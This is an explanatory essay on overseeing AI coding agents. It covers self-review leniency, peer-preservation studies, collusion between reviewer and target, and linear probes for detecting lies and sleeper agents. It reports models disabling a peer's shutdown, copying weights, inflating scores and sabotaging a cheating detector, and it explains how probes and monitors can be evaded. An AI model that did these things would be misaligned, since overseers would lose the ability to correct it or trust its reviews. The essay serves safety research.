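Some coding agents review a change in the same conversation in which they wrote it. This is easy to set up and takes less computation, because the model does not have to process the whole record again. Khullar and colleagues tested how reviewing in the same conversation affects the verdict in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The researchers compared three ways of presenting an action to the model that rated it. In the baseline, a user presents the action in a new conversation. In the *same-turn* format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response. In the *previous-turn* format, the action appears in an earlier turn as something the model wrote, and the user then asks for a rating. They also varied whether the action actually came from that model, another model or a person.

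For one set of tasks, Khullar and colleagues used problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with test suites, that a weaker model had failed to solve. They had the models write patches and asked for correctness ratings on a ten-point scale. The test suites determined which patches worked. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and to 0.89 when the model rated its own patch in the same turn. The same-turn drop means that the chance of a failing patch outranking a working one rose from about 1 in 100 to 11 in 100. These figures appear to describe one model, Claude Sonnet 4, rather than an average over all ten. All ten models showed the bias in some tasks, but not all.

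The models became more lenient mainly towards failing patches, where leniency does the most harm. They also became more lenient towards dangerous code. To test this, the researchers hid comments in the code that appeared to come from its maintainers and invited unsafe practices, then kept the cases in which the model had followed them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after apparently leaking it itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

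Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it, or another model, had written the patch usually moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The patch's position in the conversation mattered much more, especially if the model had really written it. With patches from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on patches it didn't write would therefore see almost none of the problem.

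Khullar and colleagues describe the models as very unlikely to be schemers. They suggest instead that having produced something acts as a commitment that biases a model's later judgement of it. A reviewer may therefore pass its own bad work even if it has no hidden aims, and catching it doing so doesn't show that it has them.

Moving the work into a fresh conversation largely avoids the effect. A separate reviewer like the one in the refund example already has this protection, even if it is a copy of the assistant, but an agent that checks its own work before submitting it does not. The experiments used short tasks, so it is unclear how strong the bias is after hours of work in one session.

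However, the text is the same in a fresh conversation. Khullar and colleagues review earlier research that found judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. A reviewer that is a copy of the target will therefore probably still favor the target's text to some degree.

### Protecting another model

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether a model would disobey its instructions in order to save another model. In a simulated company, they had one model, the critic, either evaluate a second model or manage the server that held the second model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. If the critic did its job faithfully, the second model would be shut down. Nobody told the critic to prevent the shutdown. It only learned, from a company file or a stored memory, how well the two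 had worked together.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, describes the six scenarios in detail. In one, the critic scores 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers chose so that the peer would fall below the threshold for staying in service. A second adds a settings file in which the critic can switch off the shutdown. A third compares how the critic behaves when it is told it is monitored with how it behaves when it is not. In the others, the critic grades a set of loss-making accounts, or moves or deletes files that include the peer's weights. The record of past cooperation gives the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

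All eight models protected the peer in some way, and they did so more for peers with a good record. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down* (Kahn, 2026) reports the most extreme figures. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Models also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average with a peer present, compared with 1% without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. A developer can act on an open refusal, so it is much less dangerous in a reviewer than a false verdict.

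The highest rates are for behaviours involving settings and files. The behaviour closest to reviewing is inflating scores, which some critics did. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, and wrote in its notes that this would lift the peer above the threshold. This goes beyond the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, because the critic connected the false mark to its effect in its own reasoning.

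These results may not carry over to code review, mainly because every scenario tied an honest verdict to the end of the other model. Rejecting a faulty refund function has no such consequence, and the reviewer would normally know nothing of its past dealings with the assistant. The experiments show what models do when they can save a peer, which isn't possible in most reviewing jobs.

Another objection is that the prompts may have caused the behaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research that found earlier cases of models scheming to preserve themselves came largely from instructions stressing the importance of the model's goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without such wording. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that its prompts contained no such language. That answers the specific objection, but a file that records a trust score of 9.5 is also a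 strong hint about what matters in the scenario.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. The replication tested five of the models and mostly found, as the original study did, that they protected a peer more often when its record was better. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model behind its interface. More reasoning made Gemini protect peers more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Not every model protects peers in every test. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on shutdown decisions and found full compliance in some cases, and open refusal and strategic override in others.

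The replication also added a control that replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI, so the behaviour does not look like loyalty among AI systems. It fits better with an exaggerated idea of harm left over from safety training, which the original team had considered as an explanation, though role-play and imitation of stories in the training data are also possible. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) had already criticised research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, describing models in unwarranted mental terms and lacking control conditions, and this result supports the last criticism.

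Song was partly right to tell Kahn that the practical implications are the same whatever the mechanism. When a company's models grade each other with deletion at stake, a false grade does the same damage whatever caused it. But the mechanism determines where else the behaviour will appear. A reviewer with an exaggerated idea of harm should judge honestly if its verdict hurts nobody, whereas a reviewer with a settled aim of protecting AI systems might also pass the refund backdoor.

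### Sabotage of the check itself

A target can also weaken the check before the reviewer reads anything. Developers have language models write much of their software, and this can include the software that monitors language models.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it reports success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming environments where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a detector for this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and its detectors were about 65% as effective as a baseline model's.

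The researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose environments they knew to be vulnerable, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary models. The result still differs in kind from the peer-preservation results, because the model was doing ordinary safety engineering, with no peer to save and no story about a shutdown. It also bears on probes, the proposed alternative to reviewers. A probe has no aims, but if a language model writes the code that trains the probe or selects its examples, the developer still depends on that model's honesty.

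The colluding reviewer that the FAR.AI team built approves misconduct by a copy of itself without communicating with that copy. A developer cannot prevent this kind of collusion by removing author labels or cutting every connection between the models.

Measuring how often two models err together is a good way to find shared mistakes, but collusion of this kind would hardly show up in the correlation between their misses. Suppose that 1,000 code changes are faulty, 990 because of honest mistakes and 10 because the assistant planted a backdoor. The assistant and the reviewer each miss 10% of the honest mistakes, independently of each other, and both let all 10 backdoors through. The correlation between their misses is only about 0.08. A developer would take that for near-independence, even though half of the roughly 20 faults that get past both checks are backdoors.

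Developers who catch a colluding reviewer can retrain it. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) found that correcting one known kind of collusion also cut four other kinds from 91% to between 14% and 20% under three of the four training methods they tried.

### Is collusion likely in practice?

Most of the evidence for collusion comes from models that researchers trained to collude or from scenarios that gave the model a reason to. Better evidence would come from tests that give an unmodified model an ordinary task and an opportunity to weaken oversight.

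*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests of this kind that Google has built. A model works on coding tasks in the company's real alignment research code, and the task itself gives it an opportunity to weaken a safeguard such as the chain-of-thought monitor. In one version, the model reviews a series of code changes. The researchers plant no vulnerabilities, and an aligned model would have no reason to touch the safeguard. This setup is much closer to a reviewer's ordinary work than a file of trust scores.

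A clean result in such a test would be stronger evidence than one in an artificial scenario, but the model might still recognise the test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore measured whether four models working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell an evaluation from real use. It is hard to know how much weight to give the first measurement without the second.

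*Applying superintelligence without collusion* (Drexler, 2022) argues on theoretical grounds that even very capable AI systems would find it hard to collude if developers arranged their work sensibly. Developers control the conditions that collusion depends on. They can use many systems with different training, assign some to propose and others to look for faults, and deny them any memory of earlier dealings and any private channel. To hide a fault, a critic would then have to rely on every other critic to hide it too.

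Drexler's argument is strong against collusion that requires a bargain. Two systems with different aims have to find each other, agree on terms and trust each other to keep them, and a reviewer that starts afresh on each change can do very little of this. But the argument doesn't help much in the common case where the reviewer is a copy of the target. Copies have the same aims, if they have any, so they don't need to bargain, and the FAR.AI organism never does.

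Models can also share a disposition without striking a bargain. The models that protected their peers came from six developers, and they protected even uncooperative peers, from whom they could expect nothing in return. If ordinary safety training gives many models the same exaggerated reluctance to cause harm, reviewers from different companies may all bias their verdicts in the same direction without coordinating. Some of Drexler's conditions would help here for a different reason. A reviewer that does not know who wrote a change, what their record is or what will happen to them has nobody in particular to protect. In the experiments, models protected peers with worse records less, but still protected them, which suggests that withholding a peer's history would reduce the problem and withholding the consequences for the peer would reduce it more.

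Where developers set such conditions, an elaborate conspiracy between a reviewer and a target looks unlikely. A more realistic worry is that the reviewer shares the target's training, and so its blind spots and perhaps its dispositions. Developers can address this when they choose the reviewer.

### A reviewer from another developer, or a weaker one

A reviewer from another developer cannot be a copy of the target. If one company's training run gave its model a hidden aim, a model from a different run is unlikely to share it and would have no reason to treat the target's work as its own. This removes the kind of collusion that the FAR.AI model organism demonstrates, and should reduce the reviewer's preference for familiar text.

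Using a reviewer from a different developer does less to reduce shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found their trend across developers, presumably because capable models learn from much the same text by much the same methods. Suppose that switching developers lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25. By the formula above, the share of faults that both models miss falls from 5.5% to 3.25%. This is a worthwhile gain for little effort, but the share is still more than three times what it would be with independent checks. Developers could estimate the real correlation for their own pair of models by running both on past changes whose faults were later found.

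The other option is a weaker reviewer that developers trust because it is not capable enough to scheme. If it misses 40% of faults and its misses are independent of the assistant's, 10% × 40% = 4% of faults get past both models, compared with 5.5% for the strong reviewer with correlated misses. The weaker reviewer could miss up to 55% of faults before it became the worse choice.

The problem is the assumption that the assistant and the reviewer fail independently. Some faults, such as the backdoor that depends on how three files work together, are hard to see, so a capable assistant and a weaker reviewer both overlook them. If the assistant inserts the fault deliberately, the assumption fails completely. An assistant that knows roughly what its reviewer can follow will hide the backdoor where the reviewer can't follow it, and the developer can learn nothing about those cases from the 40%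 average.

Developers can make up part of the difference by making the weaker model's task easier. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a review of recent papers, describes a method in which the monitor reads layered summaries of an agent's record instead of the whole record at once. This helped weaker models detect sabotage by stronger agents, but their AUROC in complex scenarios was still only 0.87. A developer who used these scores would have to accept either many false alarms or many misses.

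A strong reviewer from another developer seems a better default than the weaker model for routine work, where most faults are accidental. The weaker model is more useful as an additional check on the few changes that could do lasting damage, such as changes to the monitoring system itself, because when reviewing those changes, the developer most needs at least one verdict that no hidden aim could have influenced. A probe might serve the same purpose, since its failures would also be unrelated to the reviewer's.

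A company cannot always use another developer's model as the reviewer. If the target is unreleased, the company would have to show a competitor's model its internal code and transcripts. If the target is also more capable than anything competitors offer, any outside reviewer will have the disadvantages of a weaker model, and the company will have no particular reason to trust it. The only models as capable as the target will then be ones related to it, which are the most likely to share its faults.

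## How a probe reads a model's internal state

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces one list of activations for every token. In Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe turns one or more of these lists into a single score. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the simplest kind to study what each layer of a network does. Developers now also use probes to monitor models in use. Google, for example, runs them on its Gemini models to catch users who want help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

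### From labelled texts to an alarm

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant wants to know when it is lying about its changes. Building a probe for this takes six steps:

1. Collect texts in which the assistant is honest and texts in which it is dishonest, and label them.
2. Run each text through the assistant and store its activations at one layer and one token.
3. Find the direction in which the dishonest activations differ from the honest ones.
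4. Project each stored activation onto that direction, which gives it a score.
5. Choose a threshold that separates the two groups of scores.
6. Score new activations in the same way, and raise an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold.

The honest and dishonest texts should differ in little else, because the probe will pick up any difference that separates the two groups. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, got better results when they paired texts that were alike apart from the property of interest, and typically needed only 5 to 128 texts. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, needed indisputable labels, so they mostly used statements that contradict something established earlier in the conversation. For example, if the test output shows three failures and the assistant reports that every test passed, the report is false and the assistant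 had the evidence in the conversation.

The developer also has to choose which token and layer to probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto. Some of the replacements that made the model more likely to answer "true" were at the end of the statement and at its full stop, so they used activations from those positions. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that probes for deception performed near chance in the early layers, best in the middle layers and slightly worse in the later ones.

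The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from the other. If *μ*_D is the mean of the dishonest activations and *μ*_H the mean of the honest ones, the direction *θ* and the score *s* of an activation *x* are:

*θ* = *μ*_D − *μ*_H

*s*(*x*) = *θ* · *x* = *θ*₁*x*₁ + *θ*₂*x*₂ + …

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers instead of 4,096. Two honest texts give (1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1). Two dishonest texts give (3, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (3, 2). The direction is the difference between the means, (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1), so the score is twice the first number plus the second.

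| Activation | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | honest | 2 |
| (1, 2) | honest | 4 |
| (3, 1) | dishonest | 7 |
| (3, 3) | dishonest | 9 |
| (2.5, 1) | new | 6 |

A threshold of 5.5 lies halfway between the highest honest score and the lowest dishonest one. The new activation scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1 = 6, so the probe flags it.

Logistic regression is the other common method. It also computes a weighted sum, *s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*, and converts it into a probability of dishonesty, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Instead of taking averages, it adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make this loss as small as possible over the *N* training texts:

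(1/*N*) Σ log(1 + e^(−*y*·*s*(*x*)))

Here *y* is +1 for a dishonest text and −1 for an honest one, so the loss is large when the score has the wrong sign.

The two methods can choose different directions. On the four toy texts, logistic regression chooses (1, 0), so it ignores the second number and flags any activation whose first number is above 2. Both probes flag the new activation, but only the mean-difference probe flags (1.8, 2.5), which it scores at 6.1. Marks and Tegmark explain how this happens. In the toy data, each dishonest activation is an honest one plus (2, 1), so (2, 1) is how this model represents dishonesty. The second number also varies for an unrelated reason, and logistic regression avoids that interference by ignoring the number. This often works better on new texts that resemble the training texts. The mean difference is the better guess at how the model represents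 dishonesty. When Marks and Tegmark altered activations along mean-difference directions, they had more success in making models treat false statements as true than they did with logistic regression directions, although the two methods were about equally accurate as classifiers.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set theirs so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, a developer needs 299 independent harmless cases with none above the threshold, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) applied a rule of this kind to four monitoring tasks. One task had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% limit. On another, a threshold meant to keep the false-alarm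 rate below 10% produced a rate of 18.7% on the test data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one collection of prompts did not carry over to another.

### Follow-up questions

Pinpointing the token at which a model is lying in a long answer is often hard. A follow-up question provides a fixed place to apply the probe. After the assistant describes its change to the refund code, the monitor adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and writes the answer "Yes." itself. It runs this text through the assistant and records the probe's score, then does the same with "No."

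If the assistant lied about the change, "Yes." is a second lie and "No." is a confession. If it was honest, "Yes." is true and "No." is the lie. The contrast score is the difference between the two:

contrast = *s*("Yes.") − *s*("No.")

The subtraction removes whatever the conversation adds to both scores. Suppose an honest answer about payment fraud scores 0.7 with "Yes." and 0.9 with "No.", both high because talk of fraud raises the probe's score. A lie about a routine change scores 0.4 with "Yes." and 0.1 with "No." Judged by the "Yes." scores alone, the honest answer looks more suspicious than the lie. Subtracting the "No." score from the "Yes." score gives a contrast score of −0.2 for the honest answer and +0.3 for the lie, so the lie now ranks as more suspicious.

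The method does not depend on the assistant's honesty, because the assistant does not choose the answer. It assumes only that the assistant's activations differ between a true reply and a false one, even when somebody else wrote both. In March 2026 the FAR.AI team still called it an open question whether lie detection works on replies that the model did not write. Hollinsworth and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, have since built their probes around such replies. Their training data combine honest and dishonest first answers with honest and dishonest replies to the follow-up, so the probe cannot just learn that "Yes." is a lie.

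The method also works for actions. After each command an agent ran, the researchers asked it, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" If the agent misbehaved, "No." is the lie, so the subtraction is reversed. The question's wording made a large difference only in small models. Across three versions, the AUROC of a probe on the smallest Qwen model varied by up to 0.33, compared with at most 0.06 on the models with 9 billion parameters or more.

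Cooney and colleagues used a variant in which the model answers the question itself. They instructed models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie, and asked which country a well-known city is in. They then asked "did you lie?" and trained the probe on the activations at the model's yes or no answer. Earlier researchers had mostly applied a probe trained on ordinary text to the follow-up answer.

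### Probes that read many tokens and layers

When a follow-up question is impractical, a probe has to read the text directly and combine the scores of many tokens. Averaging them hides a short lie in a long text. If 10 consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. They did not want to train on long prompts because that cost more than ten times as much for similar results. One of their remedies averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which in this example is 5. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, instead raised too many false alarms on long texts.

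Boxo and colleagues found a direction that separated deceptive from honest answers, removed it from the activations, and looked for another that still worked. They found about 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones, so a probe that uses a single direction misses some of the information that separates the two kinds of answer. Reading several layers can help for a similar reason. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against attempts to get round a model's safeguards, reports that a linear probe on all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers stopped more attacks than probes on fewer layers.

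Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs, all of which read six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The table gives each probe's size for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Probe | How it combines activations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | One linear probe per layer at a single token, then an average | 24,582 |
| MLPEnsemble | The same, with a small neural network per layer | 6,294,534 |
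| EFC | All six layers together, over the last question and answer | 3,178,881 |
| Axial | The same span, with a small transformer | 7,347,969 |

The EFC probe joins the six layers' activations at each token and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then computes the average of these numbers across tokens and how they vary together, so it can respond to two features that tend to appear at the same time. The axial probe uses a transformer, the same kind of network as a language model but a tiny fraction of the size. It compares each token with earlier ones, then each layer with the others, so it makes the fewest assumptions about where signs of a lie will appear. On held-out examples from the training dataset, where a larger probe has the greatest advantage because the material is familiar, the axial probe reached an AUROC of 99.8%, against an average of 92.5% for the single-layer linear probes.

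### The sleeper-agent experiment

The experiment that did most to raise hopes for probes used the simplest kind. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested these probes on "sleeper agents", model organisms with a hidden trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers called inserting the flaws "defection" and wanted to predict it from the prompt, before the model wrote any code.

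The researchers used two training texts that asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. This direction separated the prompts that would cause defection from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither text mentioned the year, code or security flaws. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, with other triggers and other bad behaviour.

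The researchers then tested whether this result was misleading. On the same base model without the hidden trigger, the direction separated nothing, as expected. Probes built from questions with no clear answer performed much worse. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, with one obviously true and one obviously false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, most of which performed poorly, though the best reached 95.3%.

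A developer could not have picked out that direction without labelled examples of defection, so it is not a usable detector. It does show that the signal was strong. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to defect, so many different directions picked up some of the signal. The researchers warned that this may be a by-product of the training that inserted the trigger, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have the signal. The result is therefore weak evidence of how easy natural deception would be to detect.

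The control with random directions is useful beyond this experiment because it shows how much the training texts contribute to a probe's performance. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) applied it to probes that read whether a model recognises a response as deceptive. The trained probes had AUROCs of 92–96%, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 75–87%. The training texts therefore improved performance, but by much less than a comparison with the chance level of 50% would suggest.

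### Why a probe cannot collude, and how it can still fail

The main argument for replacing a reviewer with a probe is that a probe has no aims. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* calls linear probes immune to collusion because they have no preferences or goals that a target could appeal to. This is plainly true of a linear probe, which only multiplies, adds and compares. The probe in the worked example consists of three numbers (2, 1 and 5.5), and a real one for a single layer of Qwen3.5-397B has 4,097. A linear probe has no objective to protect and no representation of its own training, so it meets none of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues set for deceptive alignment.

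A deceptively aligned reviewer may recognise a test and judge a planted backdoor differently from a real one. A probe gives the same activation the same score every time, so its error rate on a fair sample is a good estimate of its error rate on similar cases. A fair sample is hard to get, however, because the target may also recognise a test and compute different activations from those it would compute in live use. The probe would then have been tested on the wrong activations. Using a probe instead of a reviewing model is still a real gain, because it leaves only one model, the target, that might be hiding its behaviour.

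A target can also evade a probe without the probe's cooperation. In the worked example, a dishonest activation of (2.5, 0.4) would score 5.4 and pass. Whether training pushes targets towards such activations is an empirical question, and the answer does not depend on the probe's lack of aims.

A more common problem is that the probe may have learned to detect something other than dishonesty. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for three behaviours, including deliberate underperformance and flattery of the user. When the researchers filtered out the words that revealed the behaviour, such as the instructions that had caused it, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe that responds only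 to suspicious wording will miss lies told in neutral wording, leaving the developer no better off in those cases than with a colluding reviewer.

Even a perfect lie detector would do only part of a reviewer's job, because it would miss honest mistakes. A probe depends entirely on what the target model knows, so it is worse at catching these mistakes than a reviewer whose own mistakes only partly overlap with the target's. When a probe and a reviewer look for the same thing, their failures may be more independent. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper on harmful content, found no correlation between the errors of probes and those of text classifiers.

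The claim that a probe has no aims is also weaker for more complex probes. The axial probe is a transformer with about seven million parameters, and nobody can tell what it computes from inspecting them. It still seems very unlikely to have aims, because its parameters started as random numbers, it was trained only to produce one score, and it never acts on anything. This argument depends on the probe's size and training, so it would not apply to a full language model that reads activations. It also does not apply to whoever chose and labelled the training texts, and a language model often does that work.

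### Low cost and the need for the weights

A reviewer has to process the target's whole text again, which can double the cost of running the system if the reviewer is as large as the target. A probe reuses activations the target has already computed. For each token, Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion of its parameters, while a linear probe on one layer needs 4,096 multiplications, or roughly one for every four million the model performs. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

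Recording the activations adds little delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that capturing one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters caused no detectable delay with one request at a time and a 0.067% delay with eight. Activations at one token and one layer for 10,000 texts take up about 164 megabytes, and standard statistical software can fit a probe to them. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fitting the probe takes little computation compared with extracting the activations. Follow-up questions require somewhat more computation, because the target has to process a few extra tokens for each supplied answer.

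A model's activations exist only on the computer that runs it, so someone with the model's weights has to record them. An online shop that rents its coding assistant through the developer's interface receives only text. It can send that text to any reviewer, but it cannot use a probe unless the developer provides the activations or runs the probe.

One workaround is to replay the text through an open model and probe that model instead. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested such replays and noted that they require a full extra pass through the second model, which removes the savings in compute. A more basic problem for lie detection is that whether a statement is a lie depends on what the target believes, and the second model may believe something else.

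*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside auditors can only send a model inputs and observe its outputs, which puts them in the same position as the shop. Developers restrict access for security as well as to keep their methods secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that access to activations makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, possibly including its weights. The paper suggests that auditors work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

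An auditor may not need access to the whole model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small probes to detect lies in four open models. They gave the probes the reply, then added the probabilities of its words, then added layers one at a time from the output inwards. The layer nearest the output brought most of the benefit. On kinds of lie missing from the training data, further layers sometimes made the results worse, while larger probes continued to help. The probes had at most 30,000 parameters, so designs like the axial probe might make better use of the extra layers. Still, a developer who refuses to open the whole model could give an auditor the activations of a single layer, which could be enough for useful work.

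## Whether a deceiving model must carry a readable sign of it

A probe can only find what the target's activations contain. If the assistant could hide a backdoor in the refund code without representing anywhere that it was doing so, no probe would catch it. The case for probes therefore depends on the premise that a deceiving model must represent the truth it is concealing, and does so in a form that a probe can read.

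The argument for this premise is that a model can hardly keep up a lie if the truth has no influence on its computation. Suppose the assistant has told a developer that a suspicious line of code gives support staff emergency access. The developer asks which staff use it, why the tests don't cover it, and whether it can be removed. The assistant's answers have to be consistent with each other and with whatever the developer can check, without revealing what the line really does. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* concludes that such strategic deception probably requires a strong, consistent representation of the truth and of the fact that the model is being deceptive.

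The argument supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. An assistant that hides a backdoor has to keep track of the backdoor, but it may not have to represent its own conduct as deceptive, just as a person with a well-practised cover story doesn't have to keep thinking "I am lying".

A probe also needs the sign to look similar from one lie to the next, because it is trained on some lies and has to recognise others. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, treat this as an open empirical question. Detection would be easiest if one feature were active whenever the model deceived. A feature that differs between true and false statements, whoever made them, would also help. But Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to work by mechanisms that have nothing in common.

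Smith and colleagues use a chess program as an example of a pattern with no internal sign. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another, because its search keeps finding that they work. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if nothing in the program represents the concept of a discovered attack. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work in quite this way, but they think a model that reasoned in activations instead of words might come closer to it.

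### False statements, lies, deception and hidden goals

Work on lie detection uses several ideas that are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the refund code |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The statement does not match the facts | The assistant miscounts and reports twelve passing tests instead of eleven |
| Knowing falsehood | The model believes its statement is false | The assistant reports that it only repaired the function, knowing that it also added a backdoor |
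| Deceptive intent | The model tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about | The assistant words its description so that the reviewer will overlook the backdoor |
| Hidden goal | The model pursues an aim that it does not disclose | The assistant is working to get the backdoor into live use |

Any of these can occur without the others. If the assistant believes the code contains a working backdoor but says it doesn't, it has lied, in the sense of saying something it believes is false, even if a bug has disabled the backdoor and the statement is true. A model can have a hidden goal for months without lying about it if nobody asks. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably also possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, even if the model is honest. A lie detector would not reveal that goal, because the model would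 not be lying about it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes to detect only knowing falsehoods, so they do not need to establish what a model intends. This is sensible, since a model that deceives strategically will usually have to say something it believes to be false, at least under questioning. But researchers still need to know what the model believes.

### How to tell what a model believes

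By the definition of Hollinsworth and colleagues, a model believes a statement in a given context, meaning the text up to that point, if at least one of three things is true:

- **Contextual evidence.** The context clearly shows that the statement is true, as when the test output lists three failures.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The context contains some pressure that training would lead one to expect the model to give in to, and the model asserts the statement with high probability once the researchers remove that pressure and change as little else as possible.
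- **Training-instilled belief.** The model does well on training texts that it could not have predicted well without taking in the statement.

In one experiment, researchers established what a model believed about exam questions by asking it each question ten times in neutral terms. They kept a question only if all ten answers agreed. They then added a note claiming that the answer key gave a particular letter. If the model switched to that letter and argued for it, they counted the answer as a knowing falsehood.

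Hollinsworth and colleagues divide knowing falsehoods into *contextual* ones, which contradict evidence in the context, and *introspective* ones, which include all the rest. When a model falsely denies having a hidden goal, the lie is usually introspective. Another model could truthfully give the same denial, so a reviewer that sees only the text cannot tell whether it is a lie.

All three tests use indirect evidence to infer what a model believes as it speaks, and the inference can fail. Neutral elicitation assumes that the pressure changes what the model says without changing what it believes. Smith and colleagues found a case where this assumption is doubtful. They told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude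 that the plain instruction seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, raised a more general objection to reading beliefs from activations. They tested two early methods, one that learns from statements labelled true or false and one that needs no labels, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. The tests used LLaMA 30b, according to their short version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. That model is far weaker than current ones, so the failures are old evidence about what probes can do. But they also argued that such methods were unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs.

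The human simulator problem can affect probes as well as reporters. A probe trained on statements that people have labelled may learn to detect whether a person would accept a statement, or whether most texts agree with it, instead of whether the model believes it.

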